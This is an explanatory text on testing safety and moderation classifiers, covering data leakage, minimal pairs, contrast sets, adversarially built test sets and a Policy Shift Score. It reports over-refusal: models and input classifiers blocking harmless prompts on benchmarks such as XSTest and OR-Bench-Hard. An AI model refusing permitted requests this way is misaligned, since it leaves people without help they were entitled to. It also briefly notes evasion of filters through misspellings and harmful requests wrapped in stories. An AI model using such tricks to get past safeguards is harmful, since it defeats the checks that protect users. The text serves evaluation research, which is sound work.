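In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced negatives of this kind on a large scale. They had language models write messages that break a given rule, then rewrite them to comply while keeping the topic. One of the 19 classifiers they tested, the smaller version of LlamaGuard 3, caught 44% of the violations on messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, with an F1 of 46.7. These figures imply a precision of about 50%. If half of the test messages were violations, as intended, the classifier flagged safe messages about as often as unsafe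 ones, which recall alone would not have shown.

F1 can hide the problem too. On a test set where half of the messages are violations, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%, and so does catching half of the violations with no false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu tested a larger version of their classifier on XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The version trained on the AEGIS2.0 dataset had an F1 of 78.0 and wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless prompts, while the version trained on ToxicChat had a similar F1, 77.1, but wrongly flagged 11.2%. Testers should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate separately for each held-out subcategory.

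### How the held-out kind gets back into training

A small gap is evidence of generalization only if the held-out subcategory was missing from the training data. Near-duplicates are the easiest leak to find. Islam and Surdeanu compared each test prompt with every training prompt, dividing the number of words the two share by the number of distinct words across the two. They used WildGuardMix for training and AEGIS2.0 as an out-of-domain test, yet 10.2% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 to some WildGuardMix training prompt. They point out that most test prompts had a low similarity, but a classifier can get that tenth right by memorizing training prompts. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, its measured recall is 64% instead of 60%.

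Word overlap misses paraphrases, so one remedy is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that the embeddings of the training data did not cluster near those of any test set. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* instead trains a simple model to predict from a prompt's embedding whether it comes from the training set or the test set. If the model does no better than chance, the two sets are much alike. But high accuracy doesn't prove that the test set is clean, because the model could be accurate overall even if a tenth of the test prompts were copied from the training set.

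Incomplete labels can also leave examples of the held-out subcategory in the training data. If a sarcastic message that makes a belittling comparison is labeled only as a comparison, it stays in the training data when the tester removes the sarcastic insults. The counter-narrative study dealt with a similar problem by dropping messages with several targets from its catch-all group.

Shared sources are harder to handle. If the sarcastic insults all come from a few bitter threads, the classifier can learn from other insults in those threads that certain names or topics predict insults. Keeping whole threads out of training removes these clues. Datasets also differ in how much of their content is hateful, which affects how well classifiers generalize. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) therefore resamples its datasets to 30% hateful and 70% non-hateful content before comparing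 targets.

Removing the labeled examples of sarcasm doesn't remove what a language model learned about sarcasm from general text during pretraining, and the tester usually can't remove that either. The gap therefore measures how much the sarcasm labels add to what the model learned in pretraining. It doesn't show how the model would handle a form of insult that appeared after its training. To test that, the tester can collect recent messages or change the policy in a way that can't have appeared in the model's training data.

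Finally, a single language model may write both the training and the test messages. If that model tends to begin sarcastic insults with "What a", the classifier can learn to recognize the test messages by that phrase.

### Shieldstral's separate taxonomies

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, tried to prevent some of these leaks by designing the test categories separately from the training categories. Shieldstral is a policy-conditioned classifier with 3 billion parameters that takes content and a yes/no question about a safety concern, then returns a score. Most of its 54.1 million training samples come from public datasets, but language models produced 4.4 million of them by rewriting safe texts into violations.

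The team used a taxonomy of 73 narrow categories to generate these samples. The language model had to write a text that violated one category but not a closely related one, called a sibling. The team then paired the text with a question about each category, where the correct answer is yes for the first category and no for the sibling.

The evaluation taxonomy has 52 narrow categories, whose names and boundaries differ from those in the training taxonomy. For example, it has 4 categories for hate and harassment, while the training taxonomy has 15. The test also reverses the pairing by asking one question about two texts. It pairs a question about physical violence with one text that describes violence and another that describes kidnapping. Both are harmful, so a classifier that only detects harm in general gets the second one wrong. A reader could dispute some of these labels, since kidnapping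 usually involves physical force.

By the team's count, 10 of the 12 broad classes have counterparts in the training taxonomy, and the team places drug crimes under the training class for criminal activity. Shieldstral therefore had to apply new boundaries to mostly familiar harms, so this is not a leave-one-subcategory-out test.

Calvi and colleagues first tested on a validation set, where training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1 and adding the generated data raised it to 84.4. They attribute the gain to real adaptation to new policies, because the two taxonomies differ. But the language models that wrote the validation set also wrote the generated training data, so some of the 23.3-point gain may come from learning those models' style.

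The composition of the validation set is another reason for caution. The base model answered no to everything and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items were violations. Answering yes to everything would have given an F1 of about 77. Adding the generated data to the public training data raised recall from 46.0% to 95.0%, but the published precision and recall imply that it also raised the share of negatives wrongly flagged from about 8% to about half. The training meant to teach the classifier to distinguish siblings had also made it much more likely to answer yes. The team fixed most of this by merging the weights of the two versions with those of a general-purpose model. The merged model had an F1 of 88.7 on the validation set and wrongly flagged about one in eight negatives.

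The team built the final test set with different language models and starting texts from those used for the training data. The merged Shieldstral scored 91.3 on this set, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's much larger policy-conditioned model, scored 94.1. Shieldstral's test score is better evidence of generalization than its validation scores, since knowing the style of the training texts should help less on the test set. The team compared training with and without the generated data only on the validation set, so the test score doesn't measure how much that data contributed.

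The overall scores also don't show the large differences between categories. Shieldstral scored 90.3 on bullying and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 74.7, but they were almost equal on personal attacks (94.0 and 94.8). A forum choosing between them for an insult policy would learn more from these two categories than from the averages.

### Training on one benchmark's policies

Pham and colleagues measured the effect of drawing training and test data from the same source. Their standard training data contained no explicit policies from the test benchmarks. In one experiment, they added examples generated from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for detecting whether an AI agent's actions violate a given policy. They tested classifiers trained with and without these examples on the test portion of PolicyGuardBench and on two other benchmarks, ATBench, which covers unsafe behavior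 by agents, and DynaBench, which covers policies that change from case to case.

| Benchmark | F1 without the added policies | F1 with the added policies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 | +5.48 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 | +0.14 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 | +0.39 |

Pham and colleagues expected the large gain on PolicyGuardBench, because its training and test policies come from the same safety domain. DynaBench also requires the classifier to apply a policy it is given, but the classifier's score there did not rise noticeably, as it should have if the added data had taught it to follow policies in general. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be specific to the benchmark that supplied the policies. A developer who tested only on PolicyGuardBench could easily have mistaken the gain for a general ability to apply new policies.

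## Constructing edge cases on both sides of the boundary

Holding out a subcategory tests whether a classifier recognizes a new kind of violation, but most of the held-out messages may be far from the boundary. To locate the classifier's boundary, a tester needs cases just inside the category and cases just outside it. Ordinary forum traffic contains few such cases, and they rarely come in matched sets, so testers write them or search for them.

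### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one relevant detail and have opposite correct labels. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a procedure for improving existing test sets. An expert, ideally one of the people who designed the test set, lists the distinctions it should cover and samples some of its items. The expert then edits each item as little as possible to change its correct label. One or more edited versions of an item form its contrast set. The experts work without seeing any model's answers, because those answers would draw them toward that model's particular weaknesses.

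The procedure's own measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every item correctly, including the original. When each set is a pair, random guessing gets half of the items right on average but only a quarter of the pairs. A classifier that always gives both items in a pair the same label also gets half of the items right, but none of the pairs.

The team built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. If BERT did about as well on the sampled originals as on the whole test set, it almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong, so in nearly every pair it failed, it gave both reviews the same label despite the edit. On a dataset of yes/no questions, consistency was only 59.0%, but those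 sets contained nearly five edited items on average, so a model had more chances to fail.

To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues labeled samples that other team members had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so difficulty does not explain BERT's drop. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, the human score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions could account for nearly half of the model's loss.

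Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours at that rate. The team warns that contrast sets can show that a boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is correct, because nobody can write every case near an item.

### Six pairs for the insult policy

Each of these invented pairs tests one part of the insult policy. None repeats an example from the policy, since a classifier given the policy could copy the label from it. Dana, Lee and everyone addressed as "you" have posted in the thread.

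| Part of the policy | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for criticism of what a participant wrote | "Your reply is a joke." | "You are a joke." |
| Definition of "participant" | "The mayor is a clown," where the mayor has not posted | The same message, where the mayor has posted |
| Exclusion for repeating an insult to report it or object to it | "Dana called Lee a halfwit, and she should apologize." | "Dana called Lee a halfwit, and she was right." |
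| The word "imply" in the definition of "personal insult" | "You could even follow this guide." | "Even you could follow this guide." |
| Claim that a participant lacks intelligence | "You have no experience." | "You have no brains." |
| Comparison that belittles a participant | "My dog is smarter than yours." | "My dog is smarter than you." |

A classifier that only looks up insulting words gives both messages in each pair the same label, so it gets six of the twelve messages right but never both messages in a pair. The two messages about the guide contain the same words in a different order. In the pair about the mayor, only the surrounding conversation differs, so a classifier that processes one message at a time can't label both correctly.

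A failed pair also shows the tester which clause to look at. The tester needs several dozen pairs for each clause, in varied wording, because a guess passes a single pair a quarter of the time. The test set should also include cases for R, the policy's third output. "She is a fool" should get R if the thread mentions two women and doesn't show which one the writer means, and 1 if it mentions only one woman and she has posted.

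The table leaves out banter because nobody can write a minimal pair for "You absolute muppet" when the policy doesn't determine its label. Like scenarios built from conflicting values, banter is more useful for testing whether the policy's text is enough to decide the case. Flip pairs, unlike minimal pairs, keep the case fixed and change the policy.

### One test for each distinction

Software engineers use functional tests to check a program's output on chosen inputs without looking at its code. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate speech classifiers. They started with 59 distinctions that a classifier should handle, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. They kept 29 and gave each a test with a single correct label. Eighteen tests cover hateful expressions, such as threats and slurs,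 and the other eleven cover harmless contrasts, such as a message that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

For most tests, the team wrote templates such as "I hate immigrants", then replaced "immigrants" with the names of six other groups. Five trained annotators labeled each case, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.93. The team dropped the 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case made from the same templates. The remaining 3,728 cases give a separate accuracy for each distinction.

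Two BERT models trained on different datasets had nearly equal F1 scores on randomly held-out parts of their own data (70.8 and 70.3, averaged over hateful and harmless messages). But on neutral statements that mention a protected group, such as "I live with two Muslims", one got 20.6% right and the other 58.7%.

Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 3.8% of the harmless ones that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Another service, SiftNinja, got 96.2% of those negations right, but mainly because it flagged very little; it also missed 91% of the hateful cases. These results date from December 2020 and January 2021 and are weak evidence about current services.

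Templates make it easy to produce many cases, but cases from the same template are not independent. Twenty templates filled with seven group names give 140 cases. If a classifier's accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 3.4 points for 140 independent cases. If the group name never affects the answer, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the standard error is 8.9 points.

Röttger and colleagues left out humor because their interviewees and earlier researchers did not agree on when it is hateful, so their test measures how a classifier handles borderline cases whose labels people agree on. The labels also depend on their definition of hate speech, which requires an attack on a protected group. "You make me sick" is not hate speech under that definition, but a forum might count it as a personal insult. A forum can use the method but has to check the labels against its own policy.

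About a fifth of the cases (760) test misspellings, missing spaces and digits in place of letters. "You're an 1d10t" is clearly an insult. A classifier that misses it is easy to evade, but it may still draw the boundary in the right place. The same applies to a harmful request placed inside a story to get past a filter. A tester evaluating a specification should leave such cases out of the score.

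*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote 391 cases for a moderation classifier, with at least five per label. Five cases can reveal only gross failures, because if a classifier gets four of them right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 28% to 99%.

### Harmless messages that sound alarming

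Much recent work concerns over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because of its wording. XSTest, the benchmark on which Islam and Surdeanu measured false alarms, matches 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe contrasts. *SITO* (2026) audits a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Its five types of harmless case include minimal edits and educational messages about fraud or abuse. For the insult policy, a similar case would be "I was an idiot to doubt you", which insults only its writer.

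*AOR-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to speech. The spoken words sound harmful on their own, but the background noise shows that the situation is legitimate. As with the message about the mayor, the classifier has to use the context to get the right label.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the classic over-refusal benchmarks are close to saturated for recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so they no longer separate strong models well. A harder benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, still produced refusals, but with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a separate input classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A tester who counts refusals therefore has to find out which component produced each one. A refusal also can't be treated as a category label, because a model may decline a request for reasons outside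 the policy under test.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests a distinction much like the insult policy's exclusion for repeated insults. Its contrast set, in mixed Hindi and English, separates misogynistic remarks from messages that mention or condemn them. Simple classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.93, with pair consistency of at most 0.82, while a strong language model matched the intended labels on all 416 items. The model had not seen the labels, so its agreement supports them, but it also means the test can't rank models at that level.

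*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a graded series instead of pairs. It contains 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. A third of the requests are "borderline". A series like this can show where a model starts to refuse, but it is less useful for measuring accuracy because the borderline requests may have no agreed label.

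### Having language models write the cases

Language models can now write many of these cases. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used the following recipe to make harmless instructions sound alarming:

1. **Rewrite.** Claude Sonnet 5.5 takes a harmless instruction from a public dataset and changes one or two words or phrases so that it sounds violent or criminal. The request must stay the same and the text can grow to about 1.5 times its length. One result asks for a plan "to assassinate procrastination".
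2. **Check.** A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads both versions in an order that doesn't reveal which is the original. It must find that they make the same request, that neither is harmful, and that the rewrite sounds more alarming.
3. **Filter.** The team drops rewrites that refuse the task, hedge, repeat the original or exceed twice its length.
4. **Split.** Each rewrite stays on the same side of the train/test split as its original and any near-duplicates.

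The output was 236 instructions. Without the limits on rewriting, the rewriter put violent words everywhere or changed the request. Even with them, the team read ten finished pairs and found about two weak ones, so the share of weak pairs across all pairs could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The rewriter and the checker are both from Anthropic and may share blind spots.

Both versions have the same correct label, so these are not minimal pairs. To make minimal pairs for the insult policy, the rewriter would have to change the fact that a clause depends on, such as whether "smarter than" refers to a person or a dog. The checker would then use the policy to label both messages, without knowing the intended labels. Gardner and colleagues were skeptical of automating the rewriting, because a model that can reliably move a message across the boundary must already be able to do the task. If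 the checker can't label a difficult pair correctly, the recipe discards the pair or keeps it with a wrong label.

That may be one reason why, as *SITO* warns, benchmarks written by language models can be easier than human ones and rank models differently. They can also favor particular generators. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) tested for this in a secure programming benchmark by comparing the models that built it with models that built an alternative version and models that built neither. It found no systematic advantage, and the two versions ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.9. These results may not carry over to insults, because the label of an insult depends on someone's reading of the policy, whereas running a program helps settle whether it works.

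### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

Testers can also start from a trained classifier and look for cases it gets wrong. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators write messages to fool a hate speech classifier and see its answers immediately. Other annotators checked the messages, and experts settled disputed labels. The team then trained a new classifier on the results and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. From the second round on, annotators created half of the entries by making small edits to other entries that changed the correct label, without seeing the classifier's answers. The process produced 41,255 labeled entries and a series of improved classifiers.

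The first classifier was trained on about 469,000 entries from public datasets, yet it misclassified 54.7% of the annotators' entries. That share fell to 34.3% in the second round, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because in the second round the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those it covers. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to those weaknesses, much like the gain Pham and colleagues found when they trained on one benchmark's policies.

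Most people on a forum aren't trying to fool the classifier, so we shouldn't expect the final 27.7% error rate there. That figure also understates the improvement, because the annotators got better at fooling classifiers over time.

Agreement on the labels also fell. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was 0.815 in the second round, 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Searching for mistakes may have led annotators to more debatable cases, but the team had also told them to draw on real hateful posts, and more of the entries expressed hostility indirectly.

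### Why the mistakes of one classifier make an unfair test

Suppose classifiers A and B each mislabel 10% of messages, and their errors are independent. A tester collects A's errors and runs both classifiers on them. A scores 0% and B scores 90%, though they are equally accurate. A set made of B's errors would reverse the result. Even if B mislabeled 20% of messages, it would score 80% on A's errors and look better than A.

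Real classifiers share some of their errors, so the distortion is usually smaller. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured it with 18 language models. They used each model in turn as the adversary, training simple classifiers on its internal representations and removing the test items that these classifiers predicted easily. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

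The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, and models that shared the adversary's pretrained model did especially badly. The team acknowledges that part of this change was noise. Most scores in the strongest test fell between 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed.

Wrong reference labels become concentrated in the same way. If 3% of the reference labels are wrong, and A independently mislabels 10% of messages, A will disagree with the reference on 12.4% of messages. A is right and the reference is wrong on 2.7% of all messages, so about 22% of the items in a set of A's apparent errors have wrong reference labels. If A improves until it mislabels only 2% of messages, that share rises to about 60%.

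A fairer set pools the errors of all the classifiers being compared. In the first example, at least one of A and B errs on 19% of messages, and each scores about 47% on the pooled set. They correctly tie, but their score is far below their true accuracy of 90%. The pool has to include every classifier's errors, because a third classifier with the same error rate, and errors independent of the other two, would score 90% if the tester left its errors out.

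To estimate the actual error rate, the tester also needs a random sample of ordinary messages. With 1,000 messages and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is slightly under one percentage point. The random sample will contain few borderline cases, so the tester should report its score separately from the score on the constructed set.

When people write cases from scratch, the tester can fix the labels before running any classifier. A tester who labels them afterward may be tempted to settle doubtful labels in favor of a preferred classifier. The same bias can affect which cases are chosen. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which selects smaller benchmarks by text similarity, warns that someone could adjust the selection settings afterward to favor one model, and recommends publishing the settings before any evaluation.

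A search for classifier mistakes can't follow this order exactly, because the classifiers have to run before anyone knows which cases to collect. The tester can still hide the classifiers' answers from the people who decide the final labels. Mixing in similar messages that every classifier got right also helps, because the labelers then can't assume that a classifier failed on every message they see.

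## Changing the policy while keeping the case fixed

Besides building minimal pairs, which change the message under a fixed policy, a tester can keep the message and change the policy so that the correct label flips. Under the insult policy, "That argument is idiotic" is labeled 0 because the policy excludes criticism of what a participant wrote. If the forum's owner replaces that exclusion with a line that counts abusive criticism of a participant's post as a violation, the same message is labeled 1. The message and the two policies form a flip pair.

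A classifier could pass every minimal pair for the insult policy because its everyday concept of a personal insult happens to match the policy. It can't pass flip pairs this way, because the everyday concept gives the message the same label under both policies, and that label is wrong under one of them.

### The Policy Shift Score

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, introduced a measure for this test, the Policy Shift Score (PSS). It is the share of flip pairs on which a classifier gets both labels right. Each flip pair contains one violation and one permitted case, so half of the correct labels are "block", which gives simple classifiers the following scores:

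| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 50 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Never blocks | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the policy and blocks half of the cases | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for every label | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The baselines for PSS are the same as those for consistency on minimal pairs, because a classifier that ignores the policy gives a case the same label under both policies. Always blocking has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%.

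The coin's PSS of 25 looks better than the policy-blind classifiers' 0, though it doesn't read the policy either. The reason is that the coin also gets both labels wrong in a quarter of the pairs, which a classifier that never changes its answer cannot do. In general, for evenly weighted flip pairs:

PSS = 2 × accuracy − 1 + share of pairs with both labels wrong

An accuracy of 75% therefore guarantees a PSS of at least 50%, while with an accuracy of 50% the PSS can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The share of pairs with both labels wrong is worth reporting next to the PSS, since only the difference between them shows that a classifier follows the policy.

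Song and colleagues group the pairs by image and risk category, compute the share of correct pairs in each group, and average over the groups, so pairs in smaller groups count more. An image with three blocking and three permitting policies yields nine flip pairs, and an image with one of each yields a single pair. If a classifier gets the nine right and the single one wrong, it gets 90% of the pairs right but has a PSS of 50. This weighting does not change the baselines above.

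### PolicyShiftBench

Song and colleagues built a benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, to measure this with images. It covers seven risk categories, including violence, privacy and regulated goods, and each policy adapts one category to a particular setting. For example, a privacy policy for social media blocks images that show identity documents, bank cards, phone numbers or addresses. A privacy policy for a street-view map service blocks all of these, plus clear faces and license plates. A selfie is allowed under the social media policy but violates the street-view policy.

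The benchmark contains 2,000 instances made from 265 images, so each image appears with 7.55 prompts on average. Every prompt includes seven policies, one per category, and the model must block the image if it violates any of them. The correct answer is "block" for half of the instances. Of the 28 policies, 16 also appear in the team's training data and 12 are held out, with 1,000 instances for each set.

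Three vision-language models answered yes/no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a license plate, and a majority vote settled each answer. A short program for each policy then computed the label from the answers. This makes a wrong label easy to trace, because it must come from a wrong answer about the image or a mistake in the program. All three models agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 answers, though this probably overstates their reliability, since most images plainly lack most of the features. Human reviewers who saw the labels accepted 95% of them.

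The table gives results for a selection of models, averaged over the training policies and the held-out ones. PolicyShiftGuard is the team's own classifier.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
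| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

A developer choosing by F1 would pick Qwen2.5-VL-3B (61.0) over GPT-5.4 (57.8), even though GPT-5.4 gets both labels right on nearly half of the flip pairs. Qwen's accuracy is close to 50% and its PSS is 2.4, so it behaves much like a classifier that always blocks, and such a classifier would score an even higher F1. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a model built specifically to detect unsafe content, has the same problem.

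Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower PSS than a coin, but its accuracy is above 50%, so it does respond to the policy some of the time. By the formula above, it got both labels wrong on only about 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for a coin. (This is approximate, because the accuracy and the PSS weight the cases differently.)

Larger models did better, but even the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reached a PSS of only 27.4. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped, raising the PSS of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, but the time per image rose from about 0.1 to 13 seconds.

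People who did not see the labels were right 88% of the time on the training policies and 90% on the held-out ones. Song and colleagues give no human PSS, but if the pairs are weighted evenly, these accuracies would imply a PSS of at least 76 on the training policies and 80 on the held-out ones. Since reviewers rejected about 5% of the labels, some of the apparent human errors may be errors in the benchmark.

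### How PolicyShiftGuard learned to switch

PolicyShiftGuard starts from Qwen2.5-VL and goes through two stages of training. In the first stage, Song and colleagues give it 3,000 labeled examples and shuffle the order and names of the policies, so that it can't rely on where a policy stands in the prompt. The second stage uses 1,908 pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that permits it. Besides penalizing wrong answers, the training adds a penalty unless the model's score for "block" is higher under the blocking policy by a set margin:

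pair penalty = max(0, margin − [score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy])

Without this penalty, the average F1 of the 7B model fell from 76.9 to 59.2, below the 72.9 it scored after the first stage alone. Extra examples near the boundary were therefore not enough, and the model also needed to compare the two policies directly.

Training on flip pairs raises a score that counts flip pairs, which puts the other models in the table at a disadvantage. The held-out policies show how much of the skill carries over. The 3B version's accuracy falls from 86.6% on the training policies to 61.1% on the held-out ones, and its PSS falls from 79.0 to 50.5. The drop is not strictly a generalization gap, because the two sets use different policies and mostly different images. But the held-out set is not harder for everyone, since humans and GPT-5.4 were slightly more accurate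 on it, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 78.3%.

### One reversed policy

One policy accounts for a large part of the drop. The held-out privacy policy is for a bank's identity check, so it permits only images of identity documents and bank cards. All four privacy policies in the training data block those images. On the 150 privacy cases in the held-out set, the 3B model was right 10.7% of the time and the 7B model 15.3%.

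Accuracy without the privacy cases can be recomputed from the published results for each category. The 3B model's accuracy then falls from 85.5% to 70.0%, a drop of about 16 points instead of 26. The 7B model's falls from 85.6% to 79.5%, compared with 86.3% to 69.9% when the privacy cases are included. So the 7B model handled most of the new policies fairly well but failed almost completely on the privacy policy, which reversed what it had learned. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on this benchmark, got 92.0% of the privacy cases right.

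The PSS seems to miss this failure. A privacy flip requires two privacy policies that disagree about an image, and the held-out set has only one privacy policy. The correct answer to all 150 cases also appears to be "block", because Qwen3.5-2B, which never correctly blocked an image in this set, got none of them right. This would explain why the 7B model's PSS on the held-out policies (70.4) is higher than its accuracy (69.9), which would be impossible if both covered the same evenly weighted pairs. Testers who hold out a policy should therefore hold out at least two that conflict, or report accuracy for each policy next to the PSS.

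Other held-out policies are very close to training policies. One, an anti-spam policy, blocks images whose text contains hate speech, profanity, scams, web links or sexual advertising. A policy from the second stage of training blocks the same list except for web links. A model can do well on the held-out policy by applying the training policy, and will be wrong only on images where web links decide the label.

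"Held out" therefore covers anything from one extra clause to a complete reversal. An average over such policies depends mostly on how many of each kind the benchmark's designers included.

### CoPE and contradictory training

The same difficulty affects the evidence for CoPE, a policy-conditioned text classifier with 9 billion parameters. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a method they call contradictory example training. For each of seven topics, such as hate speech or self-harm, they write a moderately strict policy and then four more that range from very permissive to very strict. For some topics, they also make three to five small variations of each policy, for instance by removing one group from those a hate speech policy protects. This gives about 15 to 25 policies per topic. They label the same texts under each policy, so the training data contains identical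 texts with opposite labels.

The text alone doesn't determine the label in this data, so a classifier has to use the policy and can't rely on what hate speech usually looks like. The approach resembles the second stage of PolicyShiftGuard's training, but has no penalty that compares two policies directly.

For the test, Chakrabarti and colleagues reserved a random set of texts and a random set of policy variants. The F1 scores on their own data were as follows:

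| Topic | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

Toxic speech is the topic closest to the insult policy. The team defines it narrowly as incivility toward other participants in a conversation. CoPE did worst on harassment here, and the team could not tell whether the topic is hard or its data is inconsistent. GPT-4o's score of 30 on harassment reflects perfect precision but only 17% recall, so it flagged only a few clear cases.

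Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that their training can produce "true policy interpretation rather than policy memorization". The contradictory labels support part of this conclusion, because a model that had memorized one boundary per topic would do badly on test policies with a different boundary. The small variations are also a demanding test in principle, because removing one group from a long policy changes few words.

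However, choosing the test variants at random leaves close relatives of every test policy in the training data. The team describes the goal as generalizing to positions between the permissive and strict extremes. A classifier could do this by finding the training policy most similar to the new one and applying that policy's boundary. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages violate a held-out variant, 200 violate its nearest training variant, and 175 violate both. Copying the training variant's labels gives an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 87.5, which is about as high as most of CoPE's scores. Only the 50 messages that violate one policy but not the other show whether the classifier responded to the change.

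The scores of classifiers with built-in categories point to the same weakness. ShieldGemma-9B, one such classifier, scored 85 on sexual content and 80 on hate speech, so many of the test labels must agree with a generic definition of the topic. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84, LlamaGuard3-8B scored 83 and ShieldGemma-9B scored 82. Because classifiers with built-in categories did almost as well as CoPE, its result doesn't show strong generalization to unseen policies, though Chakrabarti and colleagues take it as a sign of that.

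The two lead authors also have a commercial interest in the claim, because they work at Zentropi, which develops CoPE and offers it through a hosted service, although anyone can download the model. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (2026), the page for the model's second version, gives newer scores on relabeled test data. The new model averages 81 over the seven topics, compared with 78 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On harassment it scores 72, behind Gemini (75) and GPT-5.4 (74). On toxic speech it leads with 80, while GPT-5.4 scores 58, with 100% recall and 41% precision. GPT-5.4 may be applying a broader, everyday idea of toxicity than the policy allows, but the figures would look the same if the reference labels missed some violations.

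Zentropi describes the test policies as novel because none of their texts appears in the training data. A policy with one group removed counts as a different text, so the training data could still contain policies very similar to the test ones. The company has promised a separate benchmark for how well the model follows policy changes. The existing data would already allow a PSS, since the same content has opposite labels under different policy variants.

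A stronger test would leave out a whole topic, such as harassment, train on the other six, and test on conflicting harassment policies. The tester could also report the score of a method that copies the labels of the nearest training policy, as a comparison like the nearest-neighbor method used for labeled examples. A policy that reverses a familiar rule, like the one for identity checks, would be harder still. The current results show that CoPE adapts to new variants of familiar policies, which is useful to a forum that adjusts its insult policy from time to time. They are much weaker evidence that it can apply a policy about something it has never labeled.

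### Several policies at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) instead reports multi-policy accuracy, the share of texts for which every label is correct when the model receives several policies together and labels each text under all of them.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal classifier) | 52.2% |
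| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These figures look low partly because a text counts as wrong if the model mislabels it under even one policy. If the model's errors were independent and equally likely under each policy, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often a single label is right.

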